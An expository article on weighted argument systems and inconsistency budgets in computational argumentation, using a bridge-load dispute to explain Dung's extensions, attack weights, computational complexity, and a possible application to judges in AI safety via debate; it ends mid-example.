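# Weighted argument systems and inconsistency budgets: how weak attacks can be disregarded, and whether a debate judge could use the same rule

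## How one unanswered objection defeats a claim in an attack graph

A weighted argument system is a mathematical model of a dispute. It consists of a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, and a number for the strength of each attack. The model belongs to computational argumentation, a field of artificial intelligence that studies how a person or a program can reach a reasoned position from contradictory information. *Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) introduced the model together with the inconsistency budget, a limit on the total weight of attacks that a reasoner may disregard. The case for adding numbers is that in the older model it built on, which had none, a petty but true objection defeats a claim if nothing answers it.

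### Arguments, attacks and extensions

Phan Minh Dung introduced the older model in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which sought a precise account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I blames A's government for blocking negotiations by not recognising I's government. A answers that I's government does not recognise A's either. Neither can now claim victory without hurting his own case. I then adds that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, I has had the last word and A's answer is defeated.

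To capture this, Dung ignores nearly everything about an argument, including its wording and premises. He keeps only a pair, AF = (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a relation between them. The pair can be drawn as an attack graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. An arrow from A to B means, roughly, that anyone who accepts A should not accept B. The quarrel has three arguments: I's opening charge i₁, A's answer a, and I's second charge i₂. i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a.

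Dung then defines which arguments can be accepted together. A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. An argument is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks that attacker. Such a counterattack is called a defence. S is admissible if it is conflict-free and every member is acceptable with respect to S.

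The empty set is always admissible, so admissibility alone does not settle much. Dung defines stricter kinds of admissible sets, which he calls extensions. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension, which is the cautious choice, is the smallest set for which F(S) = S.

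That definition looks abstract, but a short procedure computes it, and Dunne and colleagues write it out as a loop:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Delete the accepted arguments from the graph, along with everything they attack.
3. Go back to step 1 with what is left, and stop when no unattacked argument remains.

In the quarrel, i₂ is the only unattacked argument, so it is accepted and a, which it attacks, is rejected. Only a attacks i₁, so i₁ is accepted in the second round. The grounded extension is {i₁, i₂}.

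Some graphs have no unattacked argument, so the procedure has nowhere to start. Dung's example is the Nixon diamond. Its two arguments are that Nixon is a pacifist, since he is a Quaker, and that he is not a pacifist, since he is a Republican. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, one for each argument. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension of the chosen kind, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred extensions, both arguments about Nixon are credulously accepted and neither is sceptically accepted.

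### The bridge

Suppose that engineers have written a report on a bridge, and that a dispute about it contains five arguments:

- C: "the bridge can carry the new lorry"
- O1: "the report misspells an engineer's name"
- O2: "one photograph is out of date"
- O3: "a survey found a cracked beam"
- R: "that beam has since been replaced"

O1, O2 and O3 attack C, and R attacks O3. O1 and O2 are true, so nobody rebuts them.

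In the first round, the grounded procedure accepts the unattacked arguments O1, O2 and R. In the same round, R's attack removes O3, and the attacks from O1 and O2 remove C, so the grounded extension is {O1, O2, R}. Without O1 and O2, the procedure would have accepted R, removed O3 and accepted C in the second round. R fully answers O3, the one objection that would seriously worry an engineer, but C is still rejected because of two small complaints. Answering only one of them would not save C, because a single unanswered attack has the same effect as any number of them, whatever it is about.

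C also fails under more permissive kinds of extension, so it is not even credulously accepted. Dung proved that a graph without an infinite chain of attacks has a single extension that is both grounded and preferred. The longest chain here, R on O3 on C, has two attacks, so the result applies. The same conclusion can be checked directly, because an admissible set containing C would need a member that attacks O1, and no argument does.

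O1 may not deserve an arrow at all, since a misspelt name doesn't attack a claim about load. O2 is harder to dismiss, because an old photograph could predate some recent damage to the bridge, in which case O2 does bear on C a little. The graph can't represent such a weak objection, because it allows only an arrow with full force or no arrow. Whoever draws the graph must therefore decide whether the objection counts before the procedure is applied, and no rule governs that decision.

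Another reply to O1 is that spelling has nothing to do with load. This attacks the arrow from O1 to C rather than O1 itself, which is true. Dunne and colleagues describe Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks, a version of Dung's model that allows attacks on attacks and in which C could survive. However, C's defender has to supply a separate argument against every trivial objection, while an opponent can produce such objections with almost no effort.

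### The same rule in AI debate

A similar practical problem arises in debate, a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The judge may be a human or a weaker model; *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both. The method rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still pick the honest side. Such a debate traces a path through an attack graph. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends Bali for a holiday, the other objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the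 first replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues also want a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. A judge who applied that rule literally would find against the bridge because of a misspelt name. Their sample instruction, that the winner is whoever said "the most useful true thing", lets the judge disregard a true but useless objection, but it does not specify how useless the objection has to be.

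The one-flaw rule is useful because debaters can go straight to the most contentious point, so a short debate can stand in for a huge tree of arguments. The rule is also right when a conclusion depends on every step, since one bad step then defeats it. In *Debate update*, a report on debates between human debaters, Barnes and Christiano note that even honest arguments can be long chains in which an error at any of many points could undermine the whole. They distinguish these from arguments robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. The bridge claim is robust against O1 and O2 and would not have been robust against O3, but the rule treats all three objections alike.

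Irving and colleagues saw a similar difficulty with arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. This does not help with O1, because the report gave the wrong name without hedging, and the judge needs to know how much the mistake matters to the claim about the lorry.

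### Why the weight goes on the attack

Dunne and colleagues introduce their idea with a decision about a house. One argument is that the family should buy it because it is in a good location, large enough for them and affordable. The other is that they should not buy it because it suffers from subsidence, which would be prohibitively expensive to fix. Each argument attacks the other. In Dung's model, as in the Nixon diamond, the grounded extension is empty and there is no way to choose between the arguments, although few people would hesitate.

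Each argument is strong on its own, because its premises are true or very likely true and its conclusion follows with little doubt. But the subsidence ruins the case for buying, while the location barely weakens the case against it. A strong argument can therefore make a weak attack. O1 is an extreme example, since no fact in the bridge dispute is more certain than the misspelling or less relevant to the lorry.

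Several earlier proposals assigned strength to the arguments rather than to the attacks between them. In value-based argumentation frameworks, for instance, whether an attack succeeds depends on how the social values behind the two arguments compare. Dunne and colleagues object that, in the house example, one can give the good location a low weight only by considering how the subsidence affects it, so the argument's weight is derived from the weight of the attack.

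In one example from classical logic, the strength of an attack can be measured exactly. Argument A₁ rests on the premises that a, b and c all hold and that together they imply d. In A₂, a and b hold but c does not. In A₃, none of the three holds. Both attack A₁ by contradicting its premises, A₂ on one letter and A₃ on three. The measure takes the smallest number of letters whose truth value must change to turn a situation that fits the attacker into one that fits A₁'s premises, and divides it by the total number of letters. This gives 1/3 for the attack by A₂ and 1 for the attack by A₃. These figures leave d out of the count. Including it would give 1/4 and 3/4, which keeps the same one-to-three ratio. The measure describes a pair of arguments and doesn't naturally describe either one alone.

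Assigning strengths to attacks rather than arguments also has practical advantages. A graph with n arguments has n argument strengths but up to n² attack strengths, so attack strengths can record finer distinctions. When two arguments attack each other, attack strengths allow both to be accepted if both attacks are weak enough. Argument strengths can only determine which one must be rejected, or whether both must. Changing the strength of one attack directly affects only the two arguments involved, whereas raising an argument's strength changes its standing against all its neighbours.

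The bridge example alone does not decide between weighting arguments and weighting attacks. Each of its four attacks comes from a different argument, so a number on O1 would have the same effect as a number on its arrow. The schemes differ once we add another claim, S: "the report correctly identifies the engineer who is liable for it". The misspelling barely weakens C but may defeat S, so no single strength for O1 fits both. Dunne and colleagues accept that in some situations the strength of the argument is the basic notion. An unreliable witness is a plausible case, since the unreliability weakens every attack that rests on the testimony.

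Formally, a weighted argument system is a triple W = ⟨X, A, w⟩, in which X is the set of arguments, A the set of attacks and w a function that gives each attack a real number greater than zero. The attack weight w(u,x) stands for how strong the attack of u on x is or, equivalently, how reluctant a reasoner would be to disregard it. Dunne and colleagues exclude zero because an opponent could throw out a zero-weight attack at no cost. The bridge has these weights from here on:

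| Attack | Weight |
|---|---|
| O1 (misspelt name) on C | w(O1,C) = 1 |
| O2 (old photograph) on C | w(O2,C) = 1 |
| O3 (cracked beam) on C | w(O3,C) = 6 |
| R (beam replaced) on O3 | w(R,O3) = 7 |

These numbers are judgements rather than measurements. They are based on the view that a cracked beam matters far more than a misspelling or an old photograph, and that replacing the beam slightly more than answers the crack. O1 and O2 are true but have hardly any bearing on the claim. Their attacks together weigh 2, a third of the weight of the attack that R has answered. Dung's procedure still leaves C out, because it uses only the arrows and ignores the weights.

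## The inconsistency budget of Dunne and colleagues

With an inconsistency budget, the reasoner may delete some of the graph's arrows before running Dung's procedure, provided that their weights add up to no more than a chosen number, β. Dunne, Hunter and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2009 conference paper, *Inconsistency Tolerance in Weighted Argument Systems*, and kept it in their 2010 journal article, with tidier notation.

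### Deleting attacks up to a total weight

The definition starts from the triple W = ⟨X, A, w⟩ of arguments, attacks and weights. The weight of a set R of attacks is the sum of the weights of its members:

wt(R, w) = Σ w(u,x), over all attacks (u,x) in R

The budget β can be any number from zero upwards. The function sub collects the sets of attacks that the reasoner can afford to delete:

sub(A, w, β) = {R ⊆ A : wt(R, w) ≤ β}

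Let σ be one of Dung's kinds of extension. A set S of arguments is a β-σ extension if S is a σ extension of the graph ⟨X, A \ R⟩ for some R in sub(A, w, β). This graph keeps every attack in A except those in R. Choosing grounded or preferred for σ gives the β-grounded or β-preferred extensions, respectively.

With β = 2, the budget allows four choices of what to delete in the bridge dispute: nothing, O1's attack on C, O2's attack on C, or both attacks. Each of the first three leaves at least one unanswered objection to C, so the grounded extension is still {O1, O2, R}. If both attacks are deleted, R removes O3 in the first round, C enters in the second, and the grounded extension is {O1, O2, R, C}. The two petty objections are still in the set, so the reasoner still believes that the report misspells a name but no longer counts this against the bridge.

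The budget β limits the total weight of the discarded attacks. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025), which still uses this definition, describes the budget as permission to discard attacks "that weigh up to" β. That phrase could be read as a limit on each attack separately, but the paper's worked example rules this out. With β = 3, the reasoner may discard two attacks with a combined weight of 3, but not a single attack of weight 4.

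Every weight is greater than zero, so with a budget of β = 0 the reasoner can delete no attacks and gets exactly Dung's extensions. If O1's and O2's attacks on C had weight zero, {O1, O2, R, C} would also be a 0-grounded extension, although Dung's model excludes it. Negative weights would be worse still, since deleting an attack with a negative weight would leave more of the budget for deleting others. Dunne and colleagues concede that zero weights may be interesting in some cases, but parts of their analysis would then fail.

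### The house, with numbers

The house dispute shows what happens as β grows. Let α1 be the case for buying and α2 the case against, which rests on the subsidence. Suppose α2 attacks α1 with weight 5 and α1 attacks α2 with weight 1.

| β | What the reasoner can newly afford to delete | β-grounded extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | ∅ |
| 1 | α1's attack on α2 | ∅, {α2} |
| 5 | α2's attack on α1 | ∅, {α2}, {α1} |
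| 6 | both attacks together | ∅, {α2}, {α1}, {α1, α2} |

With a budget of 1, the reasoner can disregard the weak attack, which leaves the advice not to buy, as most people would want. The result stays the same until the budget reaches 5, when the advice to buy also becomes available. At 6, one extension contains both the advice to buy the house and the advice not to buy it. This extension is conflict-free only after the disregarded attacks are deleted, since its two members attack each other in the original graph.

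A larger budget therefore allows more solutions, but the ones it adds are worse. Dunne and colleagues likewise prefer solutions that need a smaller budget. In the house dispute, this favours α2, which needs a budget of 1, over α1, which needs a budget of 5.

### Eight arguments and a budget that rises to 3

The main example in both papers has eight arguments. α4 and α5 attack each other: α4's attack on α5 has weight 1 and α5's attack on α4 has weight 2. The other six attacks all have weight 5. α4 attacks α3, which attacks α1 and α2. On the other side, α5 attacks α6, which attacks α7 and α8. Dunne and colleagues list the following extensions:

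| β | β-grounded extensions | β-preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | {α1, α2, α4, α6}, {α3, α5, α7, α8} |
| 1 | ∅, {α3, α5, α7, α8} | the same two |
| 2 | ∅, {α3, α5, α7, α8}, {α1, α2, α4, α6} | the same two |
| 3 | the same three and {α1, α2, α4, α5, α7, α8} | the same two and {α1, α2, α4, α5, α7, α8} |

At β = 0 every argument has an attacker, so the grounded procedure cannot start. With β = 1, the reasoner can delete α4's attack on α5. Nothing then attacks α5, so it is accepted and removes α4 and α6. This allows α3, α7 and α8 to be accepted, and α3 removes α1 and α2. With β = 2, the reasoner can instead delete α5's attack on α4. Then α4 is accepted and removes α3 and α5, which allows α1, α2 and α6 to be accepted. With β = 3, the reasoner can delete both attacks and accept α4 and α5 together. They remove α3 and α6, so all the other arguments are accepted.

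Each graph still has exactly one grounded extension, but every deletion within the budget produces its own graph, so there can be several extensions overall. The eight attacks here have 256 subsets, of which four have a total weight of 3 or less, and each of these four leads to a different grounded extension. Different deletions can also lead to the same extension. In the bridge dispute, the four deletions within the budget at β = 2 yield only two extensions. Raising β never removes an extension from the list, since every deletion within the old budget is also within the new one.

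The preferred extensions change less because they already included both sides of the conflict at β = 0. Raising the budget from 0 to 3 adds only one new set, which accepts both α4 and α5.

The table also shows that results can change abruptly. The eight attacks have a total weight of 33, yet raising the budget by a single unit brings in four arguments that were out at every smaller budget. Dunne and colleagues call such jumps "discontinuities" and suggest looking for them experimentally. These jumps matter when choosing β, because a small error in a weight near the threshold can change the outcome for half the arguments.

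### Every set of arguments has a price

Any argument can be accepted if the budget is large enough. Dunne and colleagues prove that for every set S of arguments there is some β at which a β-initial set contains S, where an initial set consists of arguments that nothing attacks. To prove this, they delete every attack on a member of S, which requires a budget equal to the total weight of those attacks. The grounded procedure then accepts all of S in its first round, but it may accept other arguments too. For example, no budget makes {C} on its own a grounded extension of the bridge graph, because nothing attacks O1, O2 or R, so the procedure accepts them whichever attacks the reasoner deletes.

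Each set can therefore be ranked by the smallest budget at which some extension contains it. Making C initial would require deleting attacks with a total weight of 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. Getting it into a grounded extension requires deleting a weight of only 2, since R already counters O3. Because defences can make some deletions unnecessary, finding the deletion with the lowest total weight in a large graph is a hard problem.

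The other budgets required in the bridge dispute also look sensible. Accepting O3, the cracked beam, requires a budget of 7, because the reasoner must disregard the news that the beam has been replaced. Accepting both C and O3 requires 15, the total weight of all the attacks in the graph. This is more than 2 + 7 because the reasoner must also delete O3's attack on C.

Dunne and colleagues mention a second ranking, which fixes β and counts how many β-grounded extensions contain a given set of arguments. It is less useful in the house dispute. At β = 1, α2 appears in one extension and α1 in none, but at β = 5 each appears in one, and at β = 6 each appears in two. At these larger budgets the counts are equal, so they no longer show the difference in strength that is clear from the smallest budget needed to accept each argument, which is 1 for α2 and 5 for α1.

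### Only the credulous reading forgives an objection

When there are several β-grounded extensions, an argument is credulously accepted at β if it belongs to at least one of them, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all. *ConArg* (2012), a paper on a software tool for argumentation problems, adopts both definitions. The choice matters because a larger budget affects them in opposite ways.

The reason is that the empty set of attacks weighs nothing, so deleting nothing is always allowed. Dung's original grounded extension is therefore among the β-grounded extensions at every β. An argument that belongs to all of them must belong to that one:

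sceptically accepted at β ⇒ accepted at β = 0

The same step works for preferred extensions. A sceptical reasoner can never gain an accepted argument by raising the budget, and may lose some, so tolerating weak attacks can only make a sceptical judge stricter. In the bridge dispute, C fails the sceptical test at every β, because {O1, O2, R} is always one of the extensions.

Dunne and colleagues note that sceptical acceptance has limited value for grounded extensions. They prove that some argument belongs to every β-grounded extension if and only if the original graph has an unattacked argument. An unattacked argument stays unattacked whichever attacks the reasoner deletes, so it belongs to every β-grounded extension. If the graph has no unattacked argument, its grounded extension is empty. The empty set is then one of the β-grounded extensions, because the reasoner may delete nothing, and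 so no argument belongs to all of them.

One remark by Dunne and colleagues seems to conflict with this. After the result about prices, they add that something similar holds for sceptical acceptance, which suggests that a large enough budget could secure that too. It cannot under the definition they use later, which requires an argument to belong to all the β-extensions. The remark does hold if the reasoner chooses one particular deletion within the budget and then asks whether the argument belongs to every extension of that reduced graph. But a reduced graph has only one grounded extension, so for grounded extensions this is the same as credulous acceptance.

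The sceptical reading can also serve as a safety margin for arguments that are already accepted. The 2009 paper gives a medical example. One argument is that a patient needs bypass surgery now (α1), and it is attacked by the argument that the patient will die in theatre (α2). Two arguments attack α2: without surgery the patient will die within a week (α3), and will have impaired heart function (α4). The weight of each attack is the penalty if the attacking argument is true, multiplied by that argument's probability. The weights are 50 for α2's attack on α1, 89.9 for α3's attack on α2 and 5 for α4's attack on α2.

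To defeat α1, a reasoner would have to disregard both replies to α2, which together weigh 94.9. At any smaller budget, every β-grounded extension contains α1. Dunne and colleagues then change the probabilities so that death in theatre is likely and death within a week is unlikely. The two replies now weigh 10 and 5, so α1's margin falls to 15. The bridge claim has no such margin when O1 and O2 are present. If nobody had raised them, C would be in at β = 0 and would stay sceptically accepted at every budget below 7, the weight of R's attack on O3.

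Only the credulous reading, then, can disregard a trivial objection, but with a large enough β it can disregard any objection to any claim. Suppose somebody adds the false claim D, that the bridge can carry ten of the new lorries at once. The only objection is that the engineers tested a single lorry, and a careless judge gives this objection weight 2. D now needs the same budget as C, and both are credulously accepted at β = 2. The calculation uses only the attacks and their weights, so the truth of D affects the result only if it affected the weights.

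C and D do not yet appear in the same extension, which would take a budget of 4. A credulous test applies the full budget β to each argument separately. In the house dispute at β = 5, both the case for buying and the case against pass the test, though no single extension contains both until β = 6. A debate judge who asked only whether each side's claim was credulously accepted could therefore find that both had won. Comparing the smallest budget at which each claim is accepted would at least break the tie.

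Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues (2012) propose a middle way in *Weighted Attacks in Argumentation Frameworks*. Because the empty set can prevent any argument from being sceptically accepted, they exclude it whenever a non-empty extension exists and require an argument to belong to all the remaining extensions. They also consider the interesting β to be the smallest one that produces a non-empty extension. In their example, a attacks b with weight 3, b attacks c with weight 4, and c attacks a with weight 5. At β = 3 the reasoner can delete a's attack on b, which gives {a, b}. With the empty set excluded, a and b are both sceptically accepted. In the house dispute, the same rule selects β = 1 and gives the right answer, which is not to buy.

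The rule does not help in the bridge dispute. The set {O1, O2, R} is not empty, so the smallest suitable budget is 0 and C stays out. Raising β to 2 by hand would not help either, because {O1, O2, R} would remain on the list without C. The rule was built for deadlocks, in which the unweighted model gives no answer, but in the bridge dispute that model gives a definite answer that is bad.

### Comparison with other ways of dropping attacks

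Several other extensions of Dung's model also work by removing attacks, and Dunne and colleagues compare theirs with four of them.

| Framework | When an attack drops out |
|---|---|
| Preference-based | The reasoner prefers the attacked argument to its attacker |
| Value-based | The audience ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacker |
| Resolution-based | Two arguments attack each other, and the reasoner drops one of the two attacks; every combination of such choices gets a trial |
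| Extended | An accepted argument attacks the attack itself |

In each case they show that a weighted system with a suitable budget can reproduce the other framework's grounded result. For preference-based frameworks, they start with the attacks that the preferences remove and choose a smallest subset whose deletion gives the framework's grounded extension. Each attack in this subset gets weight 1, and every other attack gets weight n² + 1, where n is the number of arguments. The budget β is the number of attacks in the subset. A graph with n arguments has at most n² attacks, so β is large enough to delete the whole subset but too small to delete any other attack.

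Value-based and extended frameworks need only small changes to this method. For resolution-based frameworks, both attacks in every mutual pair get weight 1, and β is the number of such pairs.

The other framework's extension is one of the β-grounded extensions, but usually not the only one, because the reasoner may also delete only some of the light attacks. For preference-based and extended frameworks, Dunne and colleagues can isolate the right set by listing the extensions at β and removing those already available at β − 1. This method fails for resolution-based frameworks, because a budget that covers one attack from each mutual pair also allows deleting both attacks of one pair and neither attack of another, which the resolution rule forbids. In their example, a budget of 3 therefore yields additional three-member sets that are not available at 2. Coste-Marquis and colleagues later obtained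 an exact match with preference-based frameworks, under weak conditions, by comparing β with the largest deleted weight instead of the sum of the deleted weights.

Conversely, counterexamples show that preference-based frameworks cannot reproduce every result of a weighted system. A preference-based framework has only one grounded extension once the preferences are fixed, so it cannot reproduce a list such as ∅, {α2}, {α1}. It also cannot produce some individual sets. Suppose p attacks q, q attacks r and r attacks p, all with weight 1. A budget of 3 lets the reasoner disregard all three attacks and accept all three arguments. To get the same result from preferences, the reasoner would have to prefer each argument to its attacker, but a preference order cannot be circular.

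The case against extended frameworks is a little weaker. It uses two arguments that attack each other, with ∅ and each argument alone as the extensions at β = 1. Dunne and colleagues try what they call a seemingly natural translation, adding one new argument against each of the two attacks. The rules for extended frameworks then require the new arguments to attack each other, and the grounded extension is empty. This shows that one translation fails. The more general argument is again that an extended framework has only one grounded extension, so it cannot return all three.

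They also prove that, as the number of arguments grows, the share of preference-based frameworks with a non-empty grounded extension tends to zero. The proof counts all possible graphs, and hardly any large graph drawn at random has an unattacked argument. The share also tends to zero for Dung's graphs, and real disputes are not random graphs, so the result is little evidence against preferences in particular.

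On this basis Dunne and colleagues call weighted argument systems strictly more expressive than the other four. The claim is fair about which sets of arguments the model can produce, but it is less impressive as a reason to use weights, because the constructions start from the attacks that the other framework removes and give exactly those attacks low weights. This discards the preferences or values that explained why an attack should fail, and the weights of 1 and n² + 1 that replace them don't measure anybody's view of how strong an attack is. The flexibility also has a drawback, since a budget usually offers several answers where a preference-based framework commits the reasoner to one.

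### Tolerated conflict is a different rule

Some later papers describe the budget as a limit on conflict inside the accepted set. In their introduction, Coste-Marquis and colleagues say that Dunne and colleagues limit the total weight of attacks between members of the set, but their own formal definitions follow the original and allow attacks to be deleted anywhere in the graph. *A Novel Weighted Defence and Its Relaxation in Abstract Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Rossi and Santini, 2017) also credits Dunne and colleagues with an inconsistency budget "in an extension", and two sentences later describes the removal of attacks from the graph. The paper's own rule does limit conflict inside the set, by requiring that the attacks among its members weigh no more than a chosen amount in total.

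In the bridge dispute the two rules agree. {O1, O2, R, C} contains two internal attacks with a total weight of 2, and R defends against the only attack from outside, so the set is admissible with either a tolerance of 2 or a budget of 2. In the house dispute the rules differ. {α1} and {α2} each contain one argument, which has no conflict with itself and attacks its attacker back. Both sets are therefore admissible at a tolerance of zero, so the tolerance rule gives the reasoner no grounds for choosing between them. Under the deletion budget they require 5 and 1 respectively, because disregarding an attack from a rejected argument counts against the budget. The same happens in the eight-argument example, where disregarding an attack from outside the accepted set uses the whole budget at β = 1 and β = 2.

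Internal tolerance also has an odd effect on trivial objections, as shown by an example that Bistarelli and colleagues borrow from earlier work. In a discussion of whether governments should ban smoking, a troll writes "I like turtles". The graph includes this remark as an attack of weight 1 on the proposal for a ban, and nothing attacks the remark itself. With no tolerance for conflict, the ban is rejected. A tolerance of 1 allows it to be accepted, but every set they list that contains the ban also contains the troll's remark, because the only way to neutralise an unanswered attacker under this rule is to accept it as a member. A deletion budget of 1 removes the attack, so the reasoner can accept the ban with or without the remark.

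## Finding the smallest budget that saves a claim

Let cost(x) be the smallest budget at which x belongs to some β-grounded extension. In the bridge dispute, cost(C) is 2. Anyone can confirm this by trying the deletion of each subset of the four attacks, since there are only 16. Forty attacks have more than a trillion subsets, so larger disputes need a better method.

The search is hard because the reasoner can choose which attacks to disregard. Dunne and colleagues point out that under the grounded procedure, different sets of deletions may lead to the same claim but have different total weights. The reasoner can disregard an objection, or disregard the attacks that keep a reply to it from being accepted. By contrast, making a given set of arguments admissible involves no choice, because the reasoner must delete every attack between members and every attack from an outside argument that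 no member attacks. The budget is then the total weight of those attacks.

### Trees

The choice is easy when the graph is a tree with the claim at its root. Such a graph has no cycles, and every argument except the claim attacks exactly one other.

Take any argument x and one of its attackers, u. The reasoner can neutralise u in two ways. One is to delete u's attack on x, which costs w(u,x). The other is to get some attacker y of u accepted, which costs cost(y). The cheaper option is the price of dealing with u. The reasoner must deal with every attacker of x, and in a tree the branches behind different attackers have no attacks in common, so the prices simply add up:

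cost(x) = Σ min( w(u,x), the least cost(y) among the attackers y of u ), over all attackers u of x

An unattacked argument has cost 0. If nothing attacks u, there is no reply y, so the least cost(y) is infinite and the reasoner can only delete u's attack.

In the bridge dispute, O1 has no reply, so it contributes min(1, ∞) = 1, and O2 contributes 1 for the same reason. O3 has the reply R. Nothing attacks R, so cost(R) = 0 and O3 contributes min(6, 0) = 0. Therefore cost(C) = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

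Suppose somebody attacks R by pointing out that nobody has load-tested the new beam. If this attack has weight 3, then cost(R) is 3, O3 contributes min(6, 3) = 3, and cost(C) rises to 5. If it has weight 10, disregarding the objection about the cracked beam takes less of the budget than defending the reply, so O3 contributes 6 and cost(C) is 8. However long the argument about the beam continues, it can't add more than 6 to cost(C).

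This calculation doesn't use the weight of R's attack on O3. Once R is in, it removes O3 completely, so cost(C) would still be 2 if that attack had weight 0.1 instead of 7. The formula uses each attack at most once, so a program can evaluate it quickly even on a tree with many thousands of arguments.

### When one argument attacks several others

Outside a tree, one argument may attack several others, so a single deletion can affect several branches at once. Dunne and colleagues prove that deciding whether a budget β is enough to accept x is NP-complete, even if the graph has no cycles. We can easily check a proposed set of deletions by adding up the weights and running the grounded procedure. But finding a suitable set is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method is fast in every case.

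The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into an attack graph. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. The graph has an argument φ for the whole formula and an argument for each clause that attacks φ. Each variable p gets three arguments, ¬p, p and v, where ¬p attacks p and p attacks v. The argument p also attacks every clause that contains "p", and v attacks every clause that contains "not p".

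For a formula with n variables, each variable's attack of ¬p on p has weight 1, every other attack has weight n + 1, and the budget is n. The reasoner can therefore delete any or all of the attacks of weight 1 but none of the others. If the reasoner keeps ¬p's attack, the procedure removes p and accepts v, which corresponds to making the variable false. If the reasoner deletes it, the procedure accepts p and removes v, which corresponds to making the variable true. The procedure then removes the clauses that this choice makes true. It accepts φ only when it has removed every clause, so φ is credulously accepted exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula.

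Consider a smaller formula with two variables per clause, "p or q" together with "not p or not q". If the reasoner deletes neither light attack, both variables are false and the first clause still attacks φ. If the reasoner deletes one, φ is accepted. Deleting both makes both variables true, so the second clause attacks φ, which is again not accepted. The budget of 2 allows all these deletions, so the reasoner has to find the right combination, and disregarding one attack too many can lose the claim.

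Simplifying the graph in other ways does not help much. The problem stays NP-complete even for acyclic graphs that can be drawn without crossing arrows and in which each argument attacks at most two others and is attacked by at most two. It also stays NP-complete when every attack is mutual. In Dung's unweighted model, acyclic graphs and graphs of mutual attacks are both easy.

Dunne and colleagues classify four versions of the question:

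| Question | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Can some deletion within β get x accepted? | NP-complete | One successful deletion proves the answer "yes" |
| Is x accepted after every deletion within β? | coNP-complete | One deletion that removes x proves the answer "no" |
| Is β exactly the smallest budget for x? | D^p-complete | β must be enough (an NP question) and every smaller budget too little (a coNP question) |
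| What is the smallest budget for x? | FP^NP-complete | A program could compute the number quickly if it could get instant answers to NP questions |

The sceptical result in the second row follows from adding just one argument, ψ, to the graph and having φ attack it. Then ψ is accepted after every deletion within the budget exactly when no such deletion gets φ accepted, that is, when the formula has no solution.

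For the third row, the proof needs a graph in which p and ¬p attack each other and φ cannot be accepted until the reasoner has settled every variable, which uses 1 unit of the budget per variable. Dunne and colleagues then halve the amount needed to make one chosen variable false. With this change, n is the smallest budget exactly when the formula has a solution with that variable true and none with it false.

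The proof for the last row reuses the chains and gives the light attacks weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The total weight of the deleted attacks, written in binary, then shows which variables are true. If the formula has a solution, the smallest budget encodes a complete one, so computing that budget must be at least as hard as finding that solution. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, belongs to the same class.

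Weights that keep doubling are unrealistic. With 1,000 arguments they could reach 2^1000, and Dunne and colleagues doubt that such a weight would mean anything. If no weight is much larger than the number of arguments, n, the smallest budget is at most 2n². A program can then find it by binary search, checking at each step whether the middle value is enough. For 1,000 arguments and whole-number weights, this takes at most 21 checks, though each is still an NP-complete problem.

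The halving procedure in the article's page proofs, dated September 2010, can stop too early because of a mistake in its stopping rule. It stops when the remaining range is narrower than the smallest attack weight. Suppose a attacks b with weight 2, b attacks c with weight 10, and c attacks x with weight 3. By the tree formula, cost(x) = min(3, 2) = 2. The procedure starts with the range from 0 to 3 and finds that a budget of 1.5 is not enough. The remaining range, from 1.5 to 3, is narrower than 2, so the procedure stops and returns 3 instead of 2. With whole-number weights, this can be fixed by continuing until the range is narrower than 1 and then rounding its upper end down.

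### Two-sided graphs

In the 3-SAT graph, deleting an attack can help with one clause but hurt another. This cannot happen in a bipartite graph, where the arguments fall into two groups and every attack is between the groups. A debate between two parties has this form if neither attacks its own side. Accepting another argument on the claim's side can then never harm the claim, so the reasoner cannot lose the claim by disregarding too many objections to that side.

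Dunne and colleagues state in their Proposition 16 that a program can compute the smallest budget in polynomial time when the graph is both bipartite and acyclic. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. They first convert the graph so that no argument has more than two attackers or attacks more than two others. They then work back from the claim much as in the tree formula, but if a single reply answers both attackers of an argument, they count the budget needed for that reply only once.

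The adjustment is necessary because the tree formula can count the same attack more than once. Suppose a claim about a bridge faces two heavy objections, a cracked beam and rusted bolts, and one inspection certificate answers both. An attack of weight 2 targets the certificate because the inspector's licence had lapsed. The tree formula counts this attack once for each objection and gives a budget of 4. The published method correctly gives 2, since the attack only needs to be disregarded once.

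It fails when the shared argument lies further back. Consider a longer dispute about the same two objections:

- One test shows that the crack is shallow, and another shows that the rust is shallow.
- The gauge used for the first test was faulty, and so was the gauge used for the second.
- A technician had recalibrated both gauges that morning, which answers both complaints about them.
- The recalibration certificate is unsigned. This attacks the recalibration with weight 1, and every other attack is very heavy.

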